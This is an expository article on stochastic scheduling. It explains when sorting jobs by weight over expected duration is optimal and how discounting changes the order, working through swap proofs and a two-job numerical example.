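# The Gittins index and the optimal order of jobs with random durations

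## What is the problem, and what makes one order better than another?

Stochastic scheduling is the branch of operations research that studies the best order for tasks whose durations are random. The tasks may be programs waiting for a processor, orders in a workshop or papers on a desk. Each has a value that the worker collects only on finishing it, and the worker knows the probability of each possible duration but not the actual duration. The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, rates each task separately by the best ratio of expected reward to expected time that it offers from its present state. For a large class of these problems, always working on the task with the highest index is optimal. Sometimes a much simpler sorting rule is also optimal, and in some versions of the problem neither method is.

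### The model and the two example jobs

In the basic version, one worker, usually called a server or a machine, has n jobs to do, all available at time zero. Job j takes a random time Xⱼ. The durations may have different distributions, but they are independent, so learning that one job was long doesn't change the odds for the others. The worker knows all the distributions from the start but learns a job's actual duration only when the job is complete, as Michael Pinedo explains in *Elements of Scheduling* (2020).

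Each job also has a weight wⱼ. Pinedo treats it as the cost of keeping job j in the system for another unit of time, while other authors treat it as a reward the worker receives when the job is finished. The two interpretations agree, for a mathematical reason explained later. The completion time Cⱼ is when job j finishes, measured from time zero, so it includes any time the job spent waiting for other jobs.

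Two jobs will serve as the numerical example, with time in hours.

| Job | Weight | Duration | Expected duration | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 or 9, with equal chance | 5 | 0.64 |
| B | 6 | always 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is the variance divided by the square of the mean (for A, 16/25), a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on the unit of time.

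### Policies, and what they may depend on

If durations were fixed, a plan would be a timetable. With random durations nobody can write the timetable in advance, so the solution is instead a policy, as Skutella and Uetz (2005) stress in *Stochastic Machine Scheduling with Precedence Constraints*. A policy is a rule that specifies what to work on at each moment, given what the worker has observed so far. Two examples are "Work on A for one hour; if A is still unfinished, do B to the end and then return to A" and "do B, then A". For jobs that run without interruption, Skutella and Uetz take their formal definition from Möhring, Radermacher and Weiss, in *Stochastic scheduling problems I*. At each decision time, the policy specifies which jobs start now and the latest time for the next decision. If a job finishes before then, the next decision happens when it finishes.

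A policy must be non-anticipating, which means it may use the distributions and the whole observed past, but not the durations of unfinished jobs. Starting with A whenever A is going to be short breaks this requirement. A policy may drop A if it is unfinished after the first hour, even though the worker then knows that A needs nine hours in all, because the worker learned this by working on A. For jobs that run without interruption, *Stochastic scheduling with Bernoulli-type jobs through policy stratification* (2025) requires that a decision not depend on the durations of jobs that have not yet begun.

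Preemption means interrupting a job and resuming it later with no work lost. If A is a nine-hour job and the worker leaves it after one hour, eight hours remain. *Competitive Kill-and-Restart and Preemptive Strategies for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2022) notes that when durations are known, preemption helps only if jobs become available at different dates, and that it matters much more when durations are uncertain, since an hour of work on one job may reveal that another is now the better choice.

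In an extreme case given by Pinedo, every job has some probability of taking no time at all and otherwise takes a random positive time. The best policy is to try each job for an instant, which completes all the zero-length jobs at time zero, and then put the rest in order. Without preemption, a worker who started a long job would have to finish it while the zero-length jobs waited.

Some policies are a fixed order that the worker chooses at time zero and follows whatever happens. Others let the worker change the order in response to what happens. How much this helps depends on the problem, and Pinedo gives another example in which the gain can be calculated. Three jobs each take 2 or 8 hours with equal chance. Each has a deadline at hour 1 or hour 5, also with equal chance, and the worker learns of a deadline only when it arrives. The aim here is to finish as many jobs as possible on time.

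- A fixed list achieves 0.375 on-time jobs on average.
- A worker who chooses afresh at each completion achieves 0.4375, by passing over jobs whose deadline has gone.
- With preemption as well, the figure is 0.6875, because the worker can also abandon a job as soon as its deadline passes or its second hour ends without a result.

In the basic model, which has no deadlines, choosing the next job each time one finishes is no better than following a fixed list. When a job finishes, the worker knows how much time has passed but has learned nothing about the jobs still waiting, and a delay that affects them all equally is no reason to reorder them. This is why *Sequencing Stochastic Jobs with a Single Sample* (2023), which treats one machine without preemption, considers only lists fixed in advance. In this model, changing the plan in response to events can help only if the worker does it partway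 through a job.

### Age and hazard rate

Partway through a job, the worker can observe its age, which is the amount of work it has received so far (many authors call this "attained service"). After an hour of work, A has age 1, and its age stays at 1 while it waits. *Properties of the Gittins Index with Application to Optimal Scheduling* (Aalto, Ayesta and Righter, 2010) covers jobs that all share one distribution, where the optimal policy needs only the ages. For a job like B, whose duration is known, knowing the age is equivalent to knowing the remaining time. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) also covers cases in between, such as a job with two stages of unknown length where the worker sees the first stage end.

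The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a job finishes now, given that it has not finished yet. For a duration with density f and distribution function F, the hazard rate at age x is

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

Job A's duration has no density, so we use its chance of finishing in each hour, given that it hasn't finished earlier. That chance is 1/2 in the first hour, zero in the second to the eighth, and 1 in the ninth. For B it is zero in the first three hours and 1 in the fourth. The exponential distribution is the special case with a constant hazard rate. The remaining time of an exponential job that has run all day has the same distribution as that of one that has just begun, and the squared coefficient of variation of its duration is 1.

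As work proceeds, a job's expected remaining time shrinks if its hazard rate is rising and grows if its hazard rate is falling. B has a rising hazard rate, and its remaining time runs 4, 3, 2, 1 hours. A belongs to neither class. Its expected remaining time starts at 5 hours and jumps to 8 if the first hour ends without a result.

### Two ways to score a policy

The usual objective is to minimise the expected weighted sum of completion times,

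E[w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ].

Suppose the worker does B first and A turns out to take nine hours. B finishes at hour 4 and A at hour 13, so the weighted sum of the finishing times is 6 × 4 + 6 × 13 = 102. Adding up the weight of the unfinished jobs hour by hour gives the same total, since that weight is 12 for each of the first four hours and 6 for each of the next nine.

This second way of counting shows what an order can and cannot change. The total amount of work is the same in any order, so as long as the worker never idles, the later of the two jobs finishes at hour 5 or hour 13 regardless of which went first. One order is better than another only because less weight waits, or waits for less time, before the end. Scully and Terenin use a general form of this: the sum of all completion times equals the time of the first completion, plus the time of the second, and so on. A and B have equal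 weights and a last completion that comes at hour 9 on average, so the expected cost of any policy is

6 × (expected time of the first completion + 9).

The whole problem for A and B, under this objective, is to get one of them finished early.

Someone who knew A's duration in advance would do A first when it is short, for a total of 36, and B first when A is long, for a total of 102. The average is 69. A non-anticipating worker cannot average less than 69 and should not expect to match it. Skutella and Uetz note that the analysis of online algorithms usually compares a method with an opponent that has full hindsight, while stochastic scheduling compares it with the best policy that knows no more about the future than the method does.

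The other objective is to maximise expected discounted reward. The worker receives wⱼ when job j finishes, and a reward at time t counts for only βᵗ of its face value, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then

E[w₁β^C₁ + w₂β^C₂ + … + wₙβ^Cₙ].

*Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) opens with this objective for jobs of fixed length. One can think of β as the chance that the rewards are still available an hour later. With β = 0.9, the outcome in which B finishes at hour 4 and A at hour 13 is worth 3.94 + 1.53, or about 5.46. The loss from each hour of delay is no longer constant. One more hour would reduce the value of B's reward by 0.39, but A's by only 0.15 because A is already late.

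The weighted sum of completion times is the limit of the discounted objective as the discount vanishes. To see it, write β = exp(−α), where α is the discount rate per hour, so that α goes to zero as β goes to 1. For any completion time C,

1 − αC ≤ exp(−αC) ≤ 1 − αC + α²C²/2.

Multiplying by the weights, adding up and taking expectations gives

expected discounted reward = W − α · E[w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ] + R,

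where W is the sum of the weights and R lies between zero and (α²/2) · E[w₁C₁² + … + wₙCₙ²]. No policy can affect W. The remainder R shrinks with the square of α, while the middle term shrinks only with α itself. For small α, maximising the left side therefore amounts to minimising the weighted sum of completion times.

In the outcome where the jobs finish at hours 4 and 13, the reward lost to discounting, divided by the discount rate α, is 63.4 when α is 10 per cent an hour, 96.7 at 1 per cent and 101.4 at 0.1 per cent. It approaches the 102 found above as α goes to zero.

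The argument also gives a threshold for α. If the worker never idles, every job finishes by the total duration T = X₁ + … + Xₙ, so R is at most α²W · E[T²]/2 under every such policy, provided E[T²] is finite. Hence if one such policy has an expected weighted completion time lower than another's by d, it also has a higher discounted reward at every rate α below 2d / (W · E[T²]). For A and B, W is 12 and E[T²] is 97, so a policy that is better by 6 in expected weighted completion time also has a higher discounted reward at any rate up to about 1 per cent an hour.

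The middle term is also why "weight" has two meanings. At a small discount rate α, delaying a reward w by an hour reduces its value by about αw. A job's reward is therefore proportional to the loss from delaying it, so one number can represent both.

Researchers use the limit in proofs by establishing a result with discounting and then letting the discount vanish. For queues in which new jobs keep arriving, however, Scully and Terenin note that such proofs need restrictive assumptions, for instance that a job can be in only finitely many states.

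### Should A or B go first?

B is shorter on average and its duration is certain, which is a good reason to do it first. But A has an even chance of finishing within an hour, in which case doing A first delays B very little, and that is a good reason to start with A. The better order depends on whether the worker can interrupt a job, what the criterion is, and how many machines there are. Weber's description of the field in *Stochastic Scheduling* also includes these three features.

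If the worker cannot interrupt a job, starting A may occupy them for nine hours, and the natural candidate is the reward per expected time rule, which sorts jobs by wⱼ/E[Xⱼ]. If the worker can switch jobs at any moment, the Gittins index replaces that ratio. Many real jobs fall between these two cases, and Scully and Terenin handle them by letting a job contain segments that the worker cannot interrupt.

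The criterion determines how the worker treats risk in completion times. When the cost of delay is linear, a job with equal chances of finishing at hour 1 or hour 9 has the same average cost as one that is certain to finish at hour 5, so the worker is indifferent between them, which is no longer true under discounting.

With two machines, A and B can start at once, so order matters only when there is a third job, and the problem is then harder. The order now also affects when all the work is finished, which it doesn't on a single machine. Weber notes that when durations are exponential and the machines are identical, starting the jobs with the longest expected durations first minimizes the expected finishing time of the whole batch. Suppose instead that the goal is to minimize the sum of completion times on parallel machines, without preemption. If the durations are known, a computer can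 find the best schedule quickly by sorting the jobs. If they are random, researchers do not yet have a good understanding of how hard the problem is, according to *Stochastic scheduling with Bernoulli-type jobs through policy stratification*.

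## When is it optimal to sort by reward per expected time?

Sorting by reward per expected time is optimal when the worker must finish each job once it has begun and each hour of delay to a job incurs a penalty equal to its weight. The rule serves jobs in decreasing order of wⱼ/E[Xⱼ]. Researchers call it WSEPT, for "weighted shortest expected processing time", or SEPT when all the weights are equal. The ratio is 6/5 = 1.2 for A and 6/4 = 1.5 for B, so B goes first.

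### From known to random durations

W. E. Smith proved the result for known durations in 1956, in one of the first publications in scheduling theory. If job j takes time pⱼ, an order is optimal exactly when the ratios wⱼ/pⱼ never increase from one job to the next. *Elements of Scheduling* adds that leaving the machine idle can't improve on such an order.

With equal weights, Smith's rule is to do the shortest job first. If the worker does n jobs in the order 1, 2, …, n, the completion times add up to

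n·p₁ + (n − 1)·p₂ + … + 2·pₙ₋₁ + pₙ.

The first job's duration counts n times because every job has to wait for it, so the shortest job belongs there.

Ten years later, Rothkopf (1966), in *Scheduling with Random Service Times*, showed that certain problems with random durations are equivalent to problems with known durations. For the weighted sum of completion times, one can replace each job's random duration with its expected value and then use Smith's rule to find the order. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 6*, credit Rothkopf with the basic theorems on ordering random jobs.

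### The proof by swapping neighbours

Take any fixed list in which job i comes immediately before job j, and let S be the time at which the first of the two starts. S is random, but it depends only on the jobs before the pair. The two jobs together cost

- wᵢ(S + Xᵢ) + wⱼ(S + Xᵢ + Xⱼ) if i goes first,
- wⱼ(S + Xⱼ) + wᵢ(S + Xᵢ + Xⱼ) if j goes first.

No other job notices the swap. Earlier jobs have already finished, and later ones start after S + Xᵢ + Xⱼ in both cases. Subtracting the second cost from the first leaves

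wⱼXᵢ − wᵢXⱼ.

Putting i first makes j wait for Xᵢ hours, at a cost of wⱼ an hour, and spares i a wait of Xⱼ hours. On average the difference is wⱼE[Xᵢ] − wᵢE[Xⱼ], so i should go first exactly when

wᵢ/E[Xᵢ] ≥ wⱼ/E[Xⱼ].

If a list of jobs is not in decreasing order of reward per expected time, some job comes right before one with a higher ratio. Swapping those two lowers the expected cost, so the list isn't optimal. There are finitely many lists, so at least one is optimal, and it must be in ratio order. Lists in ratio order differ only in how they arrange jobs with equal ratios, which doesn't affect the expected cost, so they are all optimal.

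The argument works because each job has a number that doesn't depend on which other jobs are waiting. An index policy always serves the job with the highest such number. If the comparison between i and j depended on the other jobs, or if i could beat j, j beat k and k beat i, swapping neighbouring jobs might never produce a final order.

For A and B, the two orders cost:

| Order | A takes 1 hour | A takes 9 hours | Expected cost |
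|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 54 | 102 | 78 |
| A first | 36 | 132 | 84 |

The gap of 6 agrees with the formula. Doing A first delays B by an average of five hours, for a loss of 30, while doing B first delays A by four hours, for a loss of 24. The extra loss from putting two neighbouring jobs in the wrong order also equals E[Xᵢ]·E[Xⱼ] times the difference between their ratios, here 5 × 4 × 0.3. Misordering jobs with nearly equal ratios therefore loses little unless the jobs are long.

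### Why only the mean duration matters

The expected cost of doing the jobs in the order 1, 2, …, n is

w₁E[X₁] + w₂(E[X₁] + E[X₂]) + … + wₙ(E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ]).

Each completion time is a sum of durations, so its expectation is the sum of their means. The rule therefore needs only the means, not the full distributions, as von Aspern, Schulz and Vairo (2026) point out in *Via a New LP Relaxation*. If A took 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 41 hours with probability 0.1, its mean would still be 5 hours and the two orders would still give 78 and 84.

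*Elements of Scheduling* illustrates Smith's rule with a graph that also works here, showing the total weight of the unfinished jobs against time. The area under the graph is the cost. Each job lowers the graph by wⱼ after pⱼ hours of work, an average downward slope of wⱼ/pⱼ, so doing the jobs with the steepest slopes first minimizes the area. With expected durations as the widths, the area is 12 × 4 + 6 × 5 = 78 if B goes first and 12 × 5 + 6 × 4 = 84 if A goes first.

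The order with the lower expected cost can turn out to cost more most of the time. Suppose A's chance of taking one hour rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Its mean falls to 4.2 hours, which is still longer than B's, so B should go first. The expected cost is 73.2 with B first and 74.4 with A first. But putting A first would save 18 in the 60 per cent of cases when A is short, and lose 30 in the other 40 per cent.

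Some methods choose the order that is most often best in a set of simulated outcomes. Baker and Trietsch advise against this, citing Portougal and Trietsch, who found that it can favour schedules whose cost is usually low but has a high mean and variance. Baker and Trietsch think someone who has to rely on a rule of thumb is likely to do better with the order that would be best if every job took its expected time.

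### The ratio of means and the mean of ratios

A natural alternative is to work out the reward per hour in each possible outcome and average the results. Job A earns 6 an hour if it is short and 6/9, or about 0.67, if it is long. The average is

E[w/X] = ½ × 6 + ½ × 0.67 = 3.33,

against 1.5 for B. Sorting by this number would put A first and raise the expected cost from 78 to 84.

The mistake is to give both outcomes the same weight, although the worker spends nine times as long in the second. Someone who did a hundred independent copies of A would earn 600 in about 500 hours, or 1.2 an hour. The hourly rates lead to the same figure if each counts in proportion to the time it lasts:

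(1 × 6 + 9 × 0.67) / (1 + 9) = 1.2.

The swap proof leads to the ratio of means because it takes expectations before it divides. The effect on B depends on how many hours it waits for A, and those hours are added together. The division is only a convenient way to turn the comparison of wⱼE[Xᵢ] with wᵢE[Xⱼ] into one number per job.

When the weight is fixed, the mean of weight divided by duration is at least the weight divided by the mean duration, because 1/x is a convex function. The two are equal only if the duration is certain. Averaging the ratios therefore overrates uncertain jobs, sometimes greatly. Suppose a job of weight 6 takes one second with probability 1 per cent and 100 hours otherwise. Its average reward per hour is about 216, nearly all of it from the one-second outcome, but its reward per expected hour is 0.06. Doing this job before B would make B wait 99 hours on average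 to save this job a four-hour wait.

### When the weight is random too

The worker may not know in advance what a job is worth, and long jobs may tend to be worth more. Let Wⱼ be the random weight of job j, which the worker learns only by doing the job. It may be correlated with the job's own duration Xⱼ, but assume that it is independent of everything about the other jobs. The swap now changes the cost by WⱼXᵢ − WᵢXⱼ. Each product combines the weight of one job with the duration of the other, so its expectation is the product of the two means. Job i should go first exactly when

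E[Wᵢ]/E[Xᵢ] ≥ E[Wⱼ]/E[Xⱼ].

The correlation affects the total cost through the term WᵢXᵢ, but that term is the same in both orders, so it cancels when we compare them. To check this, let A's weight be 2 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is still 6.

| Weight of A | B first | A first | Mean of ratios for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 if short, 10 if long | 94 | 100 | 1.56 |
| 10 if short, 2 if long | 62 | 68 | 5.11 |

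Doing B first is better by 6 in both cases, as it was when A was certain to be worth 6. A's mean of ratios more than triples from one case to the other and exceeds B's 1.5 in both.

If the worker learned a job's weight before starting it, the right number to sort by would be that weight divided by the job's expected duration given the weight. In the first row of the table, a worker who learned that A was worth 10 would also know that it takes nine hours. A's ratio would be 10/9, or about 1.11, so B should still go first. If A turned out to be worth 2, it would take one hour and its ratio would be 2, so A should go first.

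### Why reacting to events gains nothing

The swap proof compares only fixed lists, but a worker could choose each job after seeing how long the earlier ones took. *Elements of Scheduling* proves by induction that this can't help. With one job left, there is nothing to choose. Suppose that ratio order is optimal whenever n − 1 jobs remain, even among policies that react to earlier durations, and consider n jobs.

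1. The worker starts some job k, which takes Xₖ hours. Because durations are independent, the other n − 1 jobs have the same distributions afterwards as before.
2. The remaining cost is Xₖ times the total weight of those jobs, plus what they would cost if they started at time zero. Nothing the worker does now can change the first part. By assumption, ratio order minimises the second.
3. The best continuation is therefore the same whatever Xₖ turned out to be, which means that the whole policy is a fixed list with k at the top.
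4. If k doesn't have the highest ratio, the job after it does, and swapping the two lowers the expected cost.

This result requires the jobs' durations to be independent. Suppose there are two copies of A that always take the same time, either one hour or nine, and that B is also waiting. All three jobs have weight 6. The best fixed list still starts with B and has an expected cost of 162. The worker can do better by starting with a copy of A, even though its expected duration is longer than B's, because the worker then learns how long the other copy will take. If the first copy takes one hour, the other copy should come next, for a total cost of 54. If it takes nine, B should come next, for a total of 264. The average is 159.

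Marbán, Rutten and Vredeveld (2010), in *Asymptotic Optimality of SEPT in Bayesian Scheduling*, studied a less extreme case with equal weights. Jobs of one type have exponential durations with a known mean. Jobs of the other type share an unknown mean, which the worker re-estimates each time one finishes. In their model, a worker who at first expects such jobs to take 5 hours might lower the estimate to 3 after seeing one finish in an hour, or raise it to 7 after seeing one take nine. Always choosing the job with the shortest current estimate is no longer optimal, because it ignores the value of learning. But with a single job of the familiar type, they proved that this policy's expected total completion time is at most 5/4 of the optimum, and that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of unfamiliar jobs grows.

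### Which step needs which assumption

- One machine: The swap relies on job j waiting exactly Xᵢ hours for job i, and on later jobs being unaffected. Neither holds when a second machine can take the next job, and von Aspern and colleagues note that the rule can then be suboptimal.
- All jobs present at the start: Job j must be available at time S, or the two jobs can't trade places. If B arrived only at hour 1, waiting for it and doing it first would cost 90, while starting A at once would cost 84.
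- No interruption: The induction needs every unfinished job to be untouched whenever the worker makes a decision, which fails if the worker can pause A after an hour. Rothkopf proved that in some problems an optimal schedule never removes an unfinished job from service, and that in others this is false. A later section covers the interruptible jobs for which the sorting rule remains optimal.
- Independence: For fixed lists and fixed weights the swap doesn't need it, since expectations add up even when durations are correlated. Step 1 of the induction does need it, and so does the separation of WⱼXᵢ into two means.
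- Linear cost: This is why S cancels in the swap, and why only the means of Xᵢ and Xⱼ remain. If all that mattered was the number of jobs finished by the end of the first hour, A should go first, since it has an even chance of making it and B has none. Discounting also makes the cost of delay nonlinear, and the next section derives the order for that case.

The swap also relies on the durations not depending on the order. One of the standard conditions in *Sequencing for Stochastic Scheduling* is that the time to set up a job doesn't depend on which job came before it. Baker and Trietsch give the example of driving times, which are longer during rush hour and so depend on when the trip starts.

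Sorting rules can still be optimal for some nonlinear costs. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* gives conditions under which an optimal order is easy to find when durations are known and the cost per hour varies over time. In one example from *Elements of Scheduling*, a job incurs costs only while the worker is processing it, at an hourly rate equal to its weight times a price that never falls. Sorting by weight is then optimal, whatever the durations.

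If the durations are exponential, reward per expected time remains the right number for a much wider range of costs. Suppose job i incurs a penalty wᵢ if it misses a deadline that all the jobs share, and that τ hours remain. Write λᵢ = 1/E[Xᵢ]. For two neighbouring jobs with different means, Pinedo shows in *Elements of Scheduling* that the expected penalty with i first, minus that with j first, is

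(λⱼwⱼ − λᵢwᵢ) · [exp(−λᵢτ) − exp(−λⱼτ)] / (λⱼ − λᵢ).

The second factor is positive for every τ > 0, so the better order depends only on λw, the weight divided by the expected duration. The time left before the deadline affects only how much the order matters. Any cost that rises with completion time is a sum of many small penalties at successive deadlines, so the same order is optimal for every such cost, provided that the jobs' costs differ only by the factor wᵢ. When durations are known, however, the problem with a single shared deadline is equivalent to the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

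## How does discounting change the order?

If rewards lose value quickly enough while they wait, A should go before B, the reverse of the order by reward per expected time. Suppose the worker still can't interrupt a job, but the aim is now to maximise expected discounted reward, so each hour of delay multiplies a reward by β. The best order again comes from sorting the jobs by one number each, which is now

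wⱼE[β^Xⱼ] / (1 − E[β^Xⱼ]).

At β = 0.8 this index is 5.26 for A and 4.16 for B.

### The swap with discounted rewards

Write Dⱼ for E[β^Xⱼ], the fraction of its face value that job j's reward keeps on average if the job starts now. As before, compare neighbouring jobs i and j, the first of which starts at time S. The durations are independent, so the expected discounted reward from the pair is

- E[β^S] · (wᵢDᵢ + wⱼDᵢDⱼ) if i goes first,
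- E[β^S] · (wⱼDⱼ + wᵢDᵢDⱼ) if j goes first.

The swap again leaves the other jobs unaffected, and subtracting the second line from the first gives

E[β^S] · [wᵢDᵢ(1 − Dⱼ) − wⱼDⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)],

so i should go first exactly when

wᵢDᵢ/(1 − Dᵢ) ≥ wⱼDⱼ/(1 − Dⱼ).

The numerator is the value of the job's reward if the job starts now. The denominator is the average fraction of its value that each later reward loses because this job delays it.

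Weber does this calculation for known durations. Pinedo (2008), in *Single Machine Models (Stochastic)*, extends it to random ones and calls the rule WDSEPT, with a D for "discounted". He also proves that changing the order in response to events gains nothing as long as the worker can't interrupt a job. The earlier induction still works because the first job's duration discounts all later rewards by the same factor, which doesn't change their best order. With linear costs, the comparison of fixed lists held even for correlated durations, but with discounting it requires independence to replace E[β^(Xᵢ + Xⱼ)] with DᵢDⱼ.

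The start time S changes the size of the difference but not its sign, and few other cost functions have this property. In *There Are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, Rothkopf and Smith (1984) proved that a simple index rule is optimal only for linear delay costs and one class of exponential delay costs. Recomputing the indices as time passes doesn't enlarge this set, according to *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices*. The wider range of costs in the previous section was for exponential durations only.

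Even with discounting, sorting can fail if the face value of a reward changes while the job waits. *Single machine scheduling under market uncertainty* (Szmerekovsky, 2007) studies jobs of known length whose rewards drift randomly, as market prices do. For these jobs, finding the order with the highest expected present value is strongly NP-hard.

### Where the order of A and B changes

| β | Index of A | Index of B | Total value, A first | Total value, B first |
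|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 5.26 | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| 0.9 | 10.84 | 11.45 | 6.40 | 6.47 |
| 0.99 | 118.4 | 146.3 | 11.20 | 11.25 |

A and B have the same weight, so the job with the larger D goes first. At β = 0.8, A's reward keeps 80 per cent of its value if the job is short and 13 per cent if it is long, an average of 47 per cent. B's reward keeps 41 per cent, so A goes first. Finishing at hour 1 instead of hour 4 preserves another 39 percentage points, while finishing at hour 9 loses only 28, because most of the value has gone by hour 4.

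The order changes where the two values of D are equal, that is, where ½(β + β⁹) = β⁴. Dividing by β/2 gives

1 + β⁸ = 2β³,

whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.878. Below it A goes first, and above it B does. In terms of the discount rate α, the change comes at about 13 per cent an hour. The bound in the first section guaranteed that B should go first only up to about 1 per cent an hour, so for these two jobs it was very cautious.

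No ordinary interest rate comes near 13 per cent an hour. Szmerekovsky reports that researchers have largely ignored present value in machine scheduling because most jobs are too short for it to matter. He replies that an item passing through several machines or plants may take weeks, and that a "job" can also be a project for a whole company. If the durations of A and B were in years, a company that required an annual return of more than about 14 per cent should start with A.

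One of Pinedo's exercises is to show that discounting is equivalent to giving all the jobs a shared deadline that arrives at a random, exponentially distributed time. If the deadline has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each hour, a worker who starts A has a 47 per cent chance of finishing it in time, compared with 41 per cent for B.

The same swap gives an index for jobs on a machine that may break down for good. If the machine survives job j with probability πⱼ, and the job pays wⱼ only if it does, the index is wⱼπⱼ/(1 − πⱼ). *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (2025) credits the optimal sorting rule for such jobs to Mitten (1960) and Kadane (1969), and studies the harder problem in which the worker must also pay for each job they choose to attempt. The survival probabilities need not depend on how long the jobs take, so a short job that is hard on the machine can have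 a lower πⱼ than a long, gentle one.

Suppose two jobs have equal weights, and one is at least as likely as the other to be finished at any given time after starting. That job has the larger D at every β, so no discount rate changes the order. Pinedo notes that the discounted rule is equivalent to SEPT when all the jobs can be ranked in this way. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A has an even chance of being finished after one hour, when B has none, but B is certain to be finished after four hours, when A still has only an even chance.

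When rewards are unequal, discounting can reverse the order even if the durations are certain. For example, a job that pays 10 after exactly five hours earns 2 an hour, and one that pays 3 after exactly two hours earns 1.5, so the long job goes first if discounting is weak. At β = 0.8, the long job's index is 4.87 and the short job's is 5.33, so the short job goes first.

### Weak discounting and the role of variance

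With discounting, a job's index depends on the whole distribution of its duration, not just the mean, because D is the average of β^X over all possible durations. The version of A that takes 1 hour with probability 0.9 and 41 hours otherwise has the same mean as A, but at β = 0.8 its index is 15.4, almost three times A's.

When discounting is weak, the mean and the variance are nearly enough. Suppose that E[X²] is finite. For small α,

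E[exp(−αX)] ≈ 1 − αE[X] + α²E[X²]/2.

The index equals w · (1/(1 − D) − 1). Substituting the approximation for D and expanding the reciprocal gives

index ≈ w · (1/(αE[X]) + E[X²]/(2E[X]²) − 1),

with an error that vanishes as α goes to zero. The first term is reward per expected time divided by α. Since α is the same for every job, this term restores the undiscounted order when α is small enough, unless two jobs have equal ratios.

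The other two terms together equal (c² − 1)/2, where c² is the squared coefficient of variation. When two jobs have equal weights and equal means, these terms give priority to the more variable one. In an example from Pinedo, two jobs of weight 1 both take one hour on average. The duration of the first is uniform between 0 and 2 hours. The second takes exactly 0, 1 or 2 hours with equal probability, so its variance is twice as large. At a discount rate of 10 per cent an hour, their indices are 9.678 and 9.852, so the second job should go first. The approximation gives 9.667 and 9.833.

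For an exponential duration, c² is 1, so the correction is zero. The index is then exactly w/(αE[X]), which agrees with the previous section's result for exponential jobs.

For A and B, the approximation is

- 6 · (1/(5α) − 0.18) for A,
- 6 · (1/(4α) − 0.50) for B.

At β = 0.99 these are 118.3 and 146.2, very close to the exact values. Setting the two expressions equal gives α = 0.156, or β = 0.855, so the approximation predicts the reversal, but at somewhat heavier discounting than the true β = 0.878.

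Under heavy discounting, higher variance is no longer a reliable reason to put a job first. Take a job of weight 6 that takes 3 hours with probability 0.9 and 23 hours with probability 0.1. Its mean is 5 hours, like A's, but its variance is 36, compared with 16 for A. At β = 0.99 its index is 120.7, slightly above A's 118.4. At β = 0.7 its index is 2.68, well below A's 3.53, because late rewards are then worth almost nothing and the chance of finishing very early matters most. A has an even chance of finishing in the first hour, while the other job takes at least three.

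### The equivalent certain duration

D also has an interpretation in hours. Let dⱼ be the fixed duration that would reduce the reward by the same factor as the random one does on average, so that β^dⱼ = Dⱼ. Then

dⱼ = ln E[β^Xⱼ] / ln β.

At β = 0.8, job A is worth the same as a job that certainly takes 3.41 hours. A goes first because this equivalent duration is shorter than B's four hours. A's equivalent duration falls from 4.92 hours at β = 0.99 to 4.18 at β = 0.9 and 1.99 at β = 0.5, and the order changes when it equals four hours. It approaches A's mean of five hours as β approaches 1, and A's shortest possible duration, one hour, as β approaches 0.

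When independent jobs are done in a row, their equivalent durations add, because the factors D multiply. A scheduler can therefore replace every random duration with its equivalent and solve the problem as if all durations were known. With A first, the rewards in this substitute problem arrive at hours 3.41 and 7.41 and total 2.80 + 1.15 = 3.95, which equals the expected value in the original problem. *Scheduling with Random Service Times* made the same kind of reduction possible for linear costs, with the mean as the known duration.

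The equivalent duration is never longer than the mean, since βˣ is a convex function of x. A worker who maximises expected discounted reward therefore prefers a random completion date to a certain one with the same mean. Economists call this risk-seeking over time, and many people don't behave that way. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which each person made five choices between dated rewards. Only 2.9 per cent were risk-seeking every time, 12.4 per cent were always risk-averse, and the rest made some choices of each kind.

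Mu and colleagues show that someone can discount rewards on certain dates exponentially without being risk-seeking about uncertain dates. In one of their alternatives, the equivalent duration is ln E[β^(−X)] / (−ln β), which is never shorter than the mean. At β = 0.8, it is 6.59 hours for A and still four hours for B. Someone with these preferences would choose B's reward if they could have only one, even though they value a reward on any certain date exactly as the worker in this section does. The case for starting with A therefore depends on averaging discounted values as well as on impatience.

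### Rewards earned while working

So far a job has paid everything on completion. Other jobs pay as the work goes on, like a contract billed by the hour. Let Vⱼ be the expected discounted pay from job j if it starts now. The swap works as before, and i should go first exactly when

Vᵢ/(1 − Dᵢ) ≥ Vⱼ/(1 − Dⱼ).

A reward on completion is the case Vⱼ = wⱼDⱼ. If the job instead pays a constant amount ρⱼ at the end of each hour of work, and lasts a whole number of hours, then

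Vⱼ = ρⱼE[β + β² + … + β^Xⱼ] = ρⱼβ(1 − Dⱼ)/(1 − β).

Dividing by 1 − Dⱼ leaves ρⱼβ/(1 − β), which doesn't depend on the duration, so sorting by hourly pay is optimal for such jobs at every β below 1.

Working on the best-paid jobs first makes the total earned by the end of each hour as large as possible, however long the jobs turn out to be. This order is therefore best whenever later money is worth less than earlier money, even if its value doesn't fall exponentially or the worker can switch jobs partway through. Without discounting, every order earns the same total.

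Suppose that A pays 1.2 for each hour of work and B pays 1.5. Each still pays 6 on average, but now B should go first at every discount rate. At β = 0.8, the total value is 4.59 with B first and 4.21 with A first. If the same jobs pay on completion instead, starting with A is better by 0.35. Finishing A early brings a completion reward forward, but it reduces A's total pay when A pays by the hour.

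The hourly pay must be the same whatever the duration. If A instead paid a total of 6, spread evenly over its duration, it would pay 6 an hour when short and 0.67 an hour when long. At β = 0.8, its V/(1 − D) would be 6.67, compared with 6 for B, so A should go first. Sorting by first-hour pay also fails if pay changes during a job, because an uninterruptible job that starts well may then occupy the worker for many badly paid hours.

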